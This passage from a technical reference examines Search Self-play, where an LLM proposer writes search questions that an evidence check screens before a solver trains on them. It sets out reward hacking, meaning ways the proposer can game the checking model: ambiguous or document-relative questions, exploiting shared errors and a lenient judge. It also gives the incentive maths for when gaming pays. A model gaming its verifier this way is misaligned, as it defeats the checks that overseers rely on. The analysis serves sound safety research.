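In the formula, v is both the solver and the model that runs the evidence check. In practice, Lu and colleagues by default run the check with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Most of the models they trained have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose the larger model to make sampling more efficient, presumably because a more capable model rejects fewer sound questions, so the proposer has to write fewer candidates.

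A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way isn't improving entirely on its own, since a stronger, fixed model screens its questions. The proposer also cooperates with that fixed model, not with the solver it competes against, so a question can pass even if the solver would have failed it when given all the documents. But a fixed checker can't drift along with the model in training, as one that shared its parameters could.

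### What a pass means

A pass means that this model, given these documents, reached the reference answer. It doesn't prove that the model needed the documents, because it may have used its memory as well. A pass is still good evidence against the crudest kind of reward hacking, in which the proposer pairs a question with an unrelated answer.

A question can pass this check and still have more than one right answer. Suppose the proposer had asked for a twentieth-century *structure* in Devon by the architect of the Hestercombe garden. The Devon County War Memorial would also be a right answer. None of the proposer's nine passages comes from an article about the memorial, so the checking model would probably still answer "Castle Drogo", and the question would pass. The solver, which searches all of Wikipedia, could find the memorial first, give it as the answer, and score zero even though it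 was right.

A pass also does not show that the answer is true. The proposer and the solver search the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If the article on Castle Drogo had named the wrong architect, the proposer could have built its question on the error, the checking model could have repeated it, and the solver could have earned a reward for finding it.

A question can also get details slightly wrong without affecting the result. The question about George Smith asks for a politician who "established" a trading store in Alberta, but according to the solver's summary of the article, Smith bought the store in 1902. The question still reached the solver, which answered "George P. Smith".

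A sound question can also fail the check. The checking model may misread a passage, or the proposer may have relied on something it remembered. For example, if the first search hadn't returned the passage naming Lutyens as Castle Drogo's architect, the proposer could have written the same sound question from memory, and the checking model might have failed it for lack of evidence. Lu and colleagues would rather discard some good questions than train the solver on bad ones.

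## How much does the evidence check improve training?

Search Self-play lost nearly all its benefit in the one experiment that removed the evidence check. Lu and colleagues ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Its average score on seven benchmarks was 41.5 out of 100 before training, about 42.2 after self-play without the check, and 49.5 after self-play with it. Another team has since reproduced the overall gain, but nobody seems to have repeated the run without the check.

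### Results on seven benchmarks

All seven benchmarks consist of factual questions with short answers. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA require a single fact, and Lu and colleagues group these benchmarks as "general". HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle are "multi-hop", meaning the model has to combine several facts, as in the Castle Drogo question. Lu and colleagues tested on 500 random questions from each benchmark except Bamboogle, which has only 125. The model had one attempt at each question and could search up to ten times. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which also runs the evidence check, judged the answers.

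They trained nine models for 150 to 200 steps each:

| Model | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 46.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 56.3 | 3.8 |
| ZeroSearch-7B | 43.6 | 45.9 | 2.3 |
| R-Search-7B | 52.8 | 54.6 | 1.8 |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 54.8 | 56.9 | 2.1 |
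| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 | 3.4 |

Every model improved on every benchmark after self-play, across 63 comparisons. The largest gain, 26.4 points, was for a base model, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Some of that gain probably came from learning to call the search tool and give its answer in the required format. ZeroSearch, R-Search and Search-R1, which other researchers had already trained to search, gained only about 2 points each.

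### Training without the check

Lu and colleagues compared five versions of the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One had no evidence check. The other four had the check, with different numbers of unrelated documents mixed in with the proposer's search results. They report separate averages for the general and multi-hop benchmarks. The first row and last column below are calculated from their other figures.

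| Version | General | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| No evidence check | 49.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| Check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 | 46.9 |
| Check, 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| Check, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |
| Check, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

Without the check, self-play gained 0.7 points instead of 8.0, so about nine tenths of the gain depended on the check and its four unrelated documents.

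Even without the check, the model didn't end up worse than it started. Lu and colleagues say that the check keeps the solver from training on noisy or incorrect data, but the scores look more like the result of wasted training than of real damage. Under GRPO, the solver learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, so training would mostly be wasted if the proposer wrote mostly questions whose reference answers the solver never matched. It's also possible that the solver learned some useful things and some harmful ones, which roughly cancelled out. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the questions in this run were faulty.

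The check helped much more on the general benchmarks than on the multi-hop ones. With no unrelated documents, it added 9.0 points to the general score and only 1.5 to the multi-hop score. This is a little surprising, since the proposer is told to write questions that take up to three searches. The multi-hop score rose substantially only with four unrelated documents. With one or seven, it was about the same as before training.

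Lu and colleagues argue that a moderate number of unrelated documents pushes the proposer towards questions whose answers have strong and unique support, while seven confuse the checking model. That could explain the drop at seven, but not why one document did slightly worse than none. Some of this variation may be chance. They chose four documents because that setting scored best on these benchmarks, and the 49.5 in the main results appears to come from the same run, so it may be slightly too high.

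### What the check can't do alone

The evidence check isn't sufficient on its own, since several other experiments went badly with it on. Training only the solver gave the average of 44.2 already mentioned, and training only the proposer gave 41.7, almost the same as before training.

The overall average of 41.7 combines a large gain and a large loss. Training only the proposer raised the general average from 48.2 to 57.3 but lowered the multi-hop average from 36.5 to about 30. The Bamboogle score fell from 51.2 to 32.0. Training the proposer changes how the model answers questions because both roles share one network. Lu and colleagues suggest that the proposer gains general skill with the search tool, which is enough for simple questions but not for ones that need several steps.

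The choice of training rule also matters. If the solver learns by REINFORCE from one attempt at each question, instead of by GRPO from five, the average is only 42.0, about as low as when training without the evidence check.

When the proposer and solver both train under the usual rules, the solver's reward first rises and later falls slightly. Lu and colleagues take the fall as crucial evidence that the proposer has learned to write harder questions. A growing share of faulty questions would also lower the solver's reward, so the fall alone doesn't show that the questions got harder. Lu and colleagues also had an outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rate the questions' difficulty from 1 to 5, and the ratings rose during training. But the model was shown only the question, and a vague question can look difficult too.

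### Replacing the rejected questions

Because the check rejects so many questions, the program has to fill the gaps in each batch of 256. Lu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this, using Qwen2.5-7B-Base:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fill the gaps with a dummy question | 41.4 |
| Keep writing questions until 256 pass | 42.4 |
| Reuse any earlier question that passed | 44.4 |
| Reuse earlier questions, but clear the store every ten steps | 48.7 |

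Dummy questions teach the model nothing, so most of each batch is wasted early in training. The proposer can avoid this by writing new questions until the batch is full, but that takes much more compute. At the reproduction's early pass rate of 8.3%, the proposer would have to write about 3,100 questions to get 256 that pass.

Reusing stored questions takes less compute and gives the solver more practice on each one. But if the store is never cleared, the solver overfits to old questions, and the proposer learns less because the solver has mastered them.

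The best method for handling rejected questions beat the worst by 7.3 points, the same as the difference between training with and without the evidence check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two experiments used different models, so the exact match means little, but the choice of method seems to matter a great deal. A weak result from another self-play system is therefore not necessarily due to its question filter.

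### An independent reproduction

In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (May 2026), researchers at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu trained eight of the same nine models with Search Self-play. The models mostly scored a little lower than in the original experiments, both before and after training, but their gains were within 0.7 points of the original ones for every model except Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which gained 23.2 points compared with 26.4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, rose from 39.4 to 47.1, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 8.0 in the original.

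The Xiaohongshu team also tried Search Self-play on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but the average score fell from 35.1 to 34.7. All three general scores rose and all four multi-hop scores fell, much as they did for the larger model when Lu and colleagues trained only the proposer. Dr. Zero, a self-play system whose proposer starts from passages of text instead of chosen answers, reached 40.9 with the same 3-billion-parameter model.

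Small models don't always fail. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution*, report that Search Self-play raised Qwen3-4B from 45.3 to 53.9 and its instruction-tuned version from 46.1 to 55.2. (They also list results for five models from the original paper, but these match the original figures on every benchmark, so they aren't a second reproduction.)

### Giving the proposer a path to follow

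The Xiaohongshu researchers thought that so few early questions passed because the proposer started from an isolated answer, with nothing to connect it to. Their remedy uses Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. Starting from a random entry, a language model chooses one link after another until it has a path of three to seven links. One of their examples is

Einstein → ETH Zurich → Zurich → Switzerland → Bern

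The last entry is the reference answer. The proposer receives the path and a few side branches that lead to wrong answers, then searches for details to turn into a question. The question must then pass the usual evidence check.

The path has a second use. In ordinary Search Self-play, an attempt that finds every fact but the last earns the same zero as one that finds nothing. Here the entries before the answer serve as waypoints, and a wrong attempt earns

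reward = 0.3 × (share of waypoints it mentions ÷ highest share in the group)

A correct answer still earns 1, whatever route the solver took. In one published case, the solver had to name the organisation that keeps the papers of a naturalist who joined an early American expedition. It identified the expedition and the naturalist, George Hunter, but named the wrong archive. Because it had mentioned three of the four waypoints, it would earn partial credit of 0.3 if no other attempt mentioned more. The proposer's reward depends only on how many answers were correct.

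With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 49.5, compared with 47.1 for ordinary Search Self-play in the same reproduction. The base model went from 44.9 to 49.4, and the 3-billion-parameter model from 34.7 to 44.6. More questions also passed the filters. In a test after training, 61.8% of Search-R1-7B's attempts to write a question succeeded, compared with 55.4% after ordinary Search Self-play.

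Most of the improvement seems to come from the partial credit rather than the higher pass rate. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary Search Self-play averaged 54.9. Adding the paths alone raised this to 55.2, and adding the partial credit raised it to 56.1. Perhaps the pass rate matters less once the program has a good way of filling its batches. However, the Xiaohongshu team separated the two changes on only one model, which already did well before training.

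They also tested whether the accepted questions could help train a fresh model. Each trained proposer wrote questions, the filters removed the bad ones, and a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the rest. Training on questions that Search-R1-7B wrote before self-play made the fresh model slightly worse on HotpotQA, even though all of those questions had passed the evidence check. Questions written after self-play worked better, but there were also more of them (11,077 compared with 4,458), so some of the improvement may come from the larger number.

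### Sampling error, repeated runs and judges

With 500 test questions, a score of around 50 has a standard error of about 2.2 points:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.022

Sampling error is about 4.5 points on Bamboogle's 125 questions, but only about 1 point for the average of all seven benchmarks, because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. An 8-point gain in the average is therefore well beyond sampling error. The gains of about 2 points for models that could already search are less certain individually. But the models answered the same questions before and after training, which reduces the error in the difference, and all 63 scores are unlikely to have risen by luck.

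Adding the evidence check raised the average score on general questions by 9 points, which is far too much to be sampling error. The 1.5-point gain on multi-hop questions could easily be sampling error, since each multi-hop average has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Sampling error doesn't include variation between training runs. Lu and colleagues report one figure per setting and no repeated runs. The Xiaohongshu team repeated some runs on Qwen3-8B and found standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.2 points in the average. If results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct vary as little, even the odd differences between one, four and seven unrelated documents may be real. But nobody has reported repeats of those runs, and the Xiaohongshu team kept the check, with four unrelated documents, in its own training. The overall gain from Search Self-play has good support from two teams, but the evidence that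 the check is responsible for most of it comes from one model.

The solver may also learn to produce answers that score well with the judge without becoming more accurate. Lu and colleagues use a language model to mark answers in both training and testing, and it accepts answers with extra detail. The reproduction used a different test judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, and still found similar gains. The Xiaohongshu team also counted exact matches with the reference answer for six of the models. Self-play improved this stricter score for five of them, for example from 30.2 to 35.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it fell from 41.5 to 38.9, although that model's score from the judge rose by 1.9 points.

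### What "without supervision" means

Lu and colleagues describe their method as working without supervision. It does in the sense that nobody writes the training questions or demonstrates how to search, but the system still gets help from people and other models.

The list of reference answers is the most obvious help. People had already chosen these answers for questions worth asking, and two of the list's sources, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, belong to benchmarks used in the tests. The Xiaohongshu team tested how much this mattered by replacing the list with answers from the ends of its Wikidata paths and leaving the rest of Search Self-play unchanged. The average score fell from 47.1 to 46.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 54.4 to 53.7 for Search-R1-7B, so the original list seems to help only a little.

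*π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for its own search system, allowing no questions, demonstrations or annotated answers from outside, so the proposer has to generate the answers too.

The checking model is larger than most of the models in training, so removing the evidence check also removes a larger model's help. Lu and colleagues didn't test a 7-billion-parameter checker instead, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from testing questions against evidence and how much from having a stronger model do the testing.

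Two results suggest that the checker doesn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the default checker was no larger than that model, and the average score still rose by 3.4 points. In SearchMaster, Tan and colleagues checked questions with a frozen copy of the starting model, and their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 38.2 to 51.5 on six search benchmarks. SearchMaster differs from Search Self-play in several other ways, so we can't infer from its result how well Search Self-play would do with a smaller checker.

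It is less clear whether self-play can replace human-written questions. Search-R1-7B is a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it averaged 53.9, while Qwen2.5-7B-Base reached 48.7 through self-play alone. The gap is similar without those two benchmarks, at 52.5 against 46.8. Self-play then added 1.8 points to Search-R1-7B, so in this case it worked better as an addition to human-written questions than as a substitute.

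But Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which had an average exact-match score of 34.7 after Search-R1's training on human-written questions and 40.0 after π-Play. π-Play also has a teacher model that sees how the proposer built each question and guides the solver word by word, so the solver gets much more feedback than whether its answer was right.

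## Which faulty questions still pass the evidence check?

A faulty question is most likely to pass the evidence check when it has several right answers and the proposer's documents contain only one of them. Lu and colleagues give two examples of this kind of reward hacking. They publish full rollouts for one and describe the other as something the proposer could try.

### One answer in the documents, several outside

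In the published case, the proposer received the answer Otis Williams, a founder of the Motown vocal group the Temptations. It ran one search, for "otis williams", which returned articles on Williams, an actor who played him in a television series, and the unrelated bandleader Johnny Otis. The proposer's entire question was "Temptations singer".

The Temptations have had many singers, but only one stands out in these three articles. The checking model can therefore answer "Otis Williams", and the question passes. The solver has to find its own articles. In one attempt, it found articles on Williams, David Ruffin and Terry Weeks, looked for the group's most famous singer, and answered David Ruffin. Ruffin did sing lead for the group in the 1960s, but the attempt scored 0. In another attempt, the solver made four searches, concluded that the lead singer "might be" Otis Williams, and scored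 1. A stricter length filter would have stopped this question, but "Which singer belonged to the Temptations?" is longer and has the same fault.

In a hypothetical example, a proposer's searches return five biographies, and the proposer asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The checking model has the biographies and only needs to compare five dates of birth, so the question passes. Without the biographies, the solver can't know which five people the question is about. It will almost never match the reference answer, so the proposer earns close to the maximum reward of 1.

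### What the unrelated documents catch

The four unrelated documents in the check are meant to stop questions like this. The program picks them at random, so the proposer can't predict them. If one is a biography of someone born earlier, the checking model should name that person instead, and the question fails.

For a rough estimate of the proposer's risk, suppose everyone in the documents is equally likely to be the earliest-born. If one of the four unrelated documents is a biography, the reference answer is still the earliest-born person with probability 5/6, or 83%. If all four are biographies, the probability is 5/9, or 56%. So the question would still pass more often than not, but fail often enough to make other questions more attractive to the proposer.

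"Temptations singer" is much safer for the proposer, because only a document about another member of the group could make it fail. A batch has 256 rollouts. If each finds nine passages, as in the Castle Drogo round, the program draws its four documents from about 2,300 passages. Even if another rollout had found a passage about David Ruffin, the chance of drawing it would be about 1 in 570.

Random documents therefore work best against questions that compare everything in the documents, such as which person is oldest or which city is largest. They do little against questions with a few specific rival answers. The program would have to search for those answers deliberately, perhaps by entering the question into the search engine and adding the results to the check. For example, when the solver searched for "Temptations singer", the top result was Terry Weeks.

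### Other ways past the check

A faulty question can pass in at least five other ways. Lu and colleagues don't document any of them, so what follows is inferred from the design of the check.

A faulty question can pass because the checking model may guess the answer. Its prompt doesn't mention that it can call the documents insufficient. A guess also has a good chance of being right, because the documents tend to be about the reference answer. In four published rollouts, the proposer's first query contains the answer or its main words, although the proposer is instructed not to begin by searching for the answer directly. Suppose the proposer uses the nine passages from the Castle Drogo round to ask which castle in Devon Gertrude Jekyll designed. Jekyll designed no castle, but Castle Drogo is the obvious guess, so the question could easily pass.

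The checking model may also answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents without any tools on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of them in at least one of four attempts. The checking model in Search Self-play is older and can probably answer fewer such questions this way. Answering from memory also does limited harm, since a question that a model can answer correctly from memory is often sound, even if the proposer never found the evidence for it.

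A wrong reference answer can pass the check if its source document is false, as in the earlier example of an article that names the wrong architect. But the solver will often come across the same error, so the proposer earns no more than for a sound question and has little incentive to seek out such errors.

The proposer gets more reward from mistakes it shares with the checking model. If both misread a passage in the same way and the solver reads it correctly, the question passes and the solver is marked wrong. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that models are lenient towards their own work. Four models wrote flawed test questions, and each then judged the full set. On average, the models approved 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of those from other models, although Claude-4-Sonnet approved only 75.7% of its own. In Search Self-play, the checking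 model and most of the models in training belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they may well share some weaknesses.

Finally, the judge is lenient about extra detail. If the checking model replied "Otis Williams, though the group had other singers", the judge would probably mark this correct. The judge can output only "Correct" or "Wrong", so it cannot flag that the reply points to a fault in the question.

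### A borderline case

It isn't always clear whether a question is faulty. The question about Alberta politician George Smith doesn't name Duhamel, the settlement where he had his trading store. It asks only for the politician who had strong relationships with indigenous peoples and whose early twentieth-century store turned a small Alberta community into a hub for the fur trade.

The solver's first two searches returned three other Alberta politicians. One of them, Cornelius Hiebert, had set up a general store in a new village. The solver found nothing to connect Hiebert with the fur trade, searched again, and reached George P. Smith. The clues were enough to identify Smith this time, but they wouldn't be if another politician had run a similar store elsewhere in Alberta, and neither the proposer nor the evidence check searched for one.

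Naming Duhamel would have removed most of the doubt but made the question much easier. This is a general problem with writing hard search questions. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual way to make them harder is to replace names with vaguer descriptions, which often leaves a question with several correct answers or an incorrect answer. A proposer rewarded for difficulty has an incentive to keep removing details.

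### How often models answer when they shouldn't

Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted questions were faulty. Other researchers have measured a related rate, how often models answer a question when the documents don't contain enough information.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two of its three question sets come with documents. In SQuAD 2.0, the unanswerable questions look plausible, but the passage doesn't support an answer. MuSiQue questions require several facts, and the unanswerable ones lack a document the model needs. The table gives the average over the ten models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

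| Question set | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% (10–60%) | 22% (5–35%) |
| MuSiQue | 10% (2–22%) | 42% (14–74%) |

MuSiQue's task is closer to the evidence check, and the models rarely answered its unanswerable questions. This is encouraging, but the rates don't apply directly to Search Self-play. Its prompt asks for an answer and doesn't mention declining, so its checking model probably answers unanswerable questions more often. However, a faulty question passes only if the model's answer also matches the reference answer, and many guesses won't.

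Muhamed and colleagues took answerable questions and introduced flaws such as ambiguity, contradictions, missing facts and false premises. Of more than 30 models, the best declined to answer for the right reason in 73.0% of cases with one document. With several documents, the best rate was 47.4%. Declining for the wrong reason counted as a failure, so the failures include some questions that a model recognized as flawed. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

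Models can also be too cautious. In the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. A checking model that behaved this way when allowed to decline would reject most faulty questions, but also most sound ones.

### Sound questions that fail

Lu and colleagues accept that the check throws away some sound questions, which they describe as putting precision ahead of recall.

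Nobody seems to have measured how many sound questions the evidence check rejects. In the reproduction of Search Self-play, *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* treats the 8.3% of early questions that passed as the share that were well formed and answerable. That figure is inexact, because the check probably accepted some faulty questions and rejected some sound ones.

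The losses could be substantial. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested declined to answer 42% of MuSiQue questions on average, even when they had every document they needed. When four models found a document supporting the answer in the search rollouts that *LiveBrowseComp* analysed, they used it within three rounds less than a third of the time. Those models were partway through long searches. The checking model has an easier job because it typically gets about a dozen passages at once, but it can still overlook the one that matters.

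Among sound questions, the check probably rejects the hardest ones most often. If the checking model gets each step of a chain right 90% of the time, a question with two steps passes 81% of the time and one with seven steps passes 48% of the time. The checking prompt's limit of 50 words of reasoning probably makes long chains even harder to check. Since REINFORCE strengthens only the rollouts whose questions passed, the proposer would learn to write shorter chains, even when the longer ones were sound.

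Some other systems try to keep more of the hard questions. *REDSearcher* (2026), which builds a fixed set of training questions, has a strong search agent attempt each question several times and keeps the question if at least one attempt reaches the reference answer. This retains questions that the agent usually gets wrong, but it also gives faulty questions more chances to pass. If one attempt matches a faulty question's reference answer 5% of the time, at least one of eight attempts will match 34% of the time. In one of Zhu and colleagues' two methods, when a question fails, a checking agent explains why, for example that the clues are too loose or the evidence conflicts, and the agent that wrote the question revises it.

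### How strict the check has to be

The proposer's incentive depends on both kinds of error. The threshold below is this reference's own calculation. As before, s is the chance that the solver gets a sound question right, and e is the chance that it matches the reference answer of a faulty one. Let a be the probability that a sound question passes the evidence check, and b the probability that a faulty one passes. Rejected questions earn zero, so the average rewards are

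sound question: a(1 − s)

faulty question: b(1 − e)

Writing sound questions therefore pays more only if

b/a < (1 − s)/(1 − e)

With e at 0.05 and a at 0.9, the highest tolerable value of b falls quickly as the solver improves:

| Solver's success rate on sound questions (s) | b must stay below |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |

So a check that is strict enough at the start of training may be too lenient later. The proposer can partly offset this by writing harder sound questions, which lowers s. But b may also rise, because REINFORCE makes the proposer more likely to write the kinds of questions that pass, including any faulty kinds that the checking model tends to accept.

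The threshold also shows a drawback of putting precision ahead of recall. The proposer's incentive to write faulty questions depends on the ratio of b to a. If a stricter prompt halves the pass rates of both faulty and sound questions, the share of faulty questions among those accepted stays the same, and so does the incentive.

The check barely changes the incentive for questions like "Temptations singer", because they pass about as often as sound questions, so b is close to a. If the solver answers "Otis Williams" in half its attempts, e is 0.5. With s at 0.8 and both pass rates at 0.9, the proposer earns an average reward of 0.45 for the ambiguous question and 0.18 for a sound one.

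The quality of the accepted questions depends on what the proposer writes as well as on the check. Suppose the check passes 90% of sound questions (a = 0.9) and 5% of faulty ones (b = 0.05). If 8.3% of all questions pass, as they did early in the reproduction, about 96% of the proposed questions must be faulty, and so are 58% of the accepted ones. If half pass, as they did by the end of Lu and colleagues' runs, only about 5% of the accepted questions are faulty. The 58% figure is very sensitive to b, and falls to about 11% if b is 0.01. Early faulty questions may be crude enough for b to be that low, but it would be worth having people read a sample of the questions accepted in the first few steps.

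The check can be tightened by running it twice and requiring both answers to match. If the errors are independent, a falls from 0.9 to 0.81, while a b of 0.3 falls to 0.09. The ratio b/a then drops from 0.33 to 0.11, which is below the limit of 0.21 for a solver with an s of 0.8. But the errors for "Temptations singer" aren't independent, because a model that rereads the same three articles will probably answer "Otis Williams" each time.

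### Looking for a second answer

Checking whether a question has another right answer usually requires documents that the proposer didn't find. Several systems from 2026 test whether synthetic questions have a unique answer, but not all of them search for such documents. *MTA-Agent* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to check that the answer is correct and unique, giving it only the question, the answer and the source text. GPT-5.1 might have learned in training that the Temptations had other singers, but the source text wouldn't show it.

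Other systems let the checking models search. *REDSearcher* examines its agent's attempts and discards a question if the agent plausibly found another valid answer. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which builds medical questions, requires both repeated runs of one model and several different models to reach the reference answer. Repeating one model isn't enough because a gap in its knowledge can cause the same misjudgment every time. *SciLENS* (2026) picks four models at random from a pool of twenty. Each runs its own searches, and all four must agree that the answer is correct and unique. Any of these methods would have a good chance of finding David Ruffin.

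Zhu and colleagues go further in their other method, which gives one model the job of finding rival answers. A model called the Generator starts with two or three vague clues about the chosen answer, and the Attacker searches for something else that fits all of them. If it succeeds, the Analyzer adds a clue that rules the rival out, and the Attacker tries again, for up to ten rounds. Given "Temptations singer", the Attacker could return David Ruffin, and the Analyzer could add that the singer owns the rights to the group's name, which is true of Otis Williams. This repairs the question instead of discarding it, but the loop also stops if a rival exists and the Attacker fails to find it.

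*LiveBrowseComp*, a set of 335 questions for testing models rather than training them, has the most thorough check for multiple valid answers. Four models attempt each question eight times with search tools, and people check whether any answer that differs from the intended one also meets every condition in the question. Even this can't guarantee that the intended answer is unique, according to the paper. Search Self-play couldn't use people this way because it needs up to 256 new questions at every step.

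These heavier checks still let some bad questions through. When people reviewed 500 questions from *REDSearcher*, a little over 85% passed. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 100 of their own questions and found that fewer than 10% had a clear mismatch between question and answer. Muhamed and colleagues required all four of their models to approve each test item, and an expert then passed 93.1% of a sample from one of their two sets and 88.3% from the other. The reviewers applied different standards, but an error rate of around one in ten seems common. Search Self-play uses a much lighter check, so its rate could easily be higher.

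Faulty questions pass partly because search agents are poor at noticing ambiguity unless told to look for it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 211 search tasks with deliberately ambiguous or false details, where the agent should ask the user for clarification. It scores detection with F1, which penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The best model scored 64.5% without a warning and 75.6% when its prompt mentioned possible ambiguity. Across ten models, the average rose from 45.3% to 64.9%. Search Self-play's checking prompt contains no such warning, and adding one would take almost no effort.

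Search Self-play could also collect alternative answers with little extra compute, because the solver already attempts every accepted question five times. When the solver answers "David Ruffin" in one attempt, a checking model could read the documents from that attempt and decide whether Ruffin also fits the question. Counting disagreements would not be enough, because the solver also gives different answers to sound questions that are too hard for it.

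## What is gained by also asking the question without search or documents?

A model can sometimes pass the evidence check from memory. The *closed-book check* tests for this by asking a model the same question without documents or a search tool. If the model answers correctly, the training program throws the question away.

The evidence check keeps a question if the model answers it correctly, whereas the closed-book check rejects it. The two are easy to confuse because both could be described as solving a question without tools.

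Search Self-play prompts its proposer to write questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge, but none of its filters tests whether a model can answer them without search or documents.

### Four possible results

| Answered from the documents? | Answered from memory? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The documents contain the answer, and the model needed them. Keep the question. |
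| Yes | Yes | The question is probably sound, but a solver could answer it without searching. Drop it. |
| No | No | The question may be faulty, or it may be sound and too hard for the model, or the proposer may have missed the evidence. Drop it, since nobody can tell which. |
| No | Yes | The question may be sound, but the documents lack the evidence or confused the model. The model may also have guessed. Drop it. |

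If a model fails a question without the documents and answers it correctly with them, the documents probably made the difference. This comparison works best when the same model takes both tests. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, a 2025 paper on building questions for search agents, describes a method that uses a different model for each. The method first removes the questions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answers from memory, which were only 2% of the total. It then gives Gemini 2.5 Flash the right web pages mixed with distracting ones, and removes questions that Gemini gets wrong, can't solve or finds several answers to. Gemini may know things that Qwen doesn't, so some of its correct answers may still come from memory.

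In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use both tests to build a set of 429 questions for evaluating search agents. They reason that if a model can't answer from the intended documents, the question is ambiguous, the reference answer is wrong or the evidence is insufficient. This inference is fairly safe when the model receives only the documents that contain the evidence, as it does here, but less safe when other documents are mixed in, as in Search Self-play. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini all the documents for their multi-hop questions, it answered 79.7% correctly with the evidence at the front and 62.0% with the evidence in the middle.

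If a model fails to answer a question closed-book, that alone is very weak evidence that the question is good. Few models can name the architect of an obscure castle, and none can name the architect of a castle that doesn't exist, so both questions pass the closed-book check.

Used alone, the check can increase the share of faulty questions. Suppose 10% of the questions are faulty, and the model, answering from memory, matches the reference answer on 40% of the sound questions but only 2% of the faulty ones. Removing the questions it matches leaves a set in which about 15% are faulty.

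The proposer's reward may already discourage some of the questions that the closed-book check would catch. If the solver can answer a question from memory, it will usually be right every time, so a zero-sum reward gives the proposer nothing for that question. The check is more useful when the solver can produce the answer from memory only some of the time, because GRPO would then reinforce the attempts that happened to do so, including any that never searched.

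### Questions that only appear to need several searches

A question can get the best result on both tests and still teach a search agent very little. For example, the invented question "Which architect, who laid out a garden at Hestercombe with Gertrude Jekyll, designed Castle Drogo?" seems to require several facts, but one search for Castle Drogo gives the answer. Tan and colleagues call such questions "pseudo multi-hop".

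Questions that need fewer searches than planned seem to be common. In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions meant to take three to seven searches, and then attempt each one four times. At least one attempt matched the reference answer for 71% of the questions, but only 18% both had a match and needed as many searches as planned.

Xu and colleagues also had Gemini sort the questions that turned out too easy by cause:

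| Why the question was too easy | Share |
|---|---|
| One document contained several of the facts | 35% |
| The question was too specific | 31% |
| One query found several of the documents | 21% |
| The question only looked complicated | 13% |

The proposer can't easily foresee the first and third causes, because they depend on the document collection and the search engine. Finding them requires attempting the question, so in SAGE the proposer sees the search agent's attempts and revises the question. After three rounds of this, 50% of the questions met both conditions.

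Gemini attributed 74% of the questions that no attempt matched to failures by the search agent, mostly because the agent hadn't found the right documents. It attributed 19% to errors by the proposer and 7% to ambiguity. Gemini's labels are probably rough, but they suggest that even repeated failure *with* search is poor evidence that a question is faulty.

### How SearchMaster builds and filters a question

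SearchMaster, which Tan and colleagues at the Chinese company JD presented in August 2026, combines a closed-book check with measures against pseudo multi-hop questions. One model both proposes and solves the questions. It can search a local collection of about 15 million documents, open a document, or find a phrase in one it has opened. A frozen copy of the starting model, the *verifier*, checks the questions and marks the answers.

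The proposer starts from a random document. It picks something mentioned there, searches for a connected document, takes a new fact from that one, and continues. It has to write down the result as an evidence chain. For the Castle Drogo question, a chain could be

Gertrude Jekyll → Hestercombe → Edwin Lutyens → Castle Drogo

The proposer then writes a question that should require the whole chain and should not be answerable from any single document. Tan and colleagues introduced the chain because they saw some proposers stay close to the first document and ask about a fact in it, while others explored several documents but left the links between them out of the question.

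Each question then has to pass four filters:

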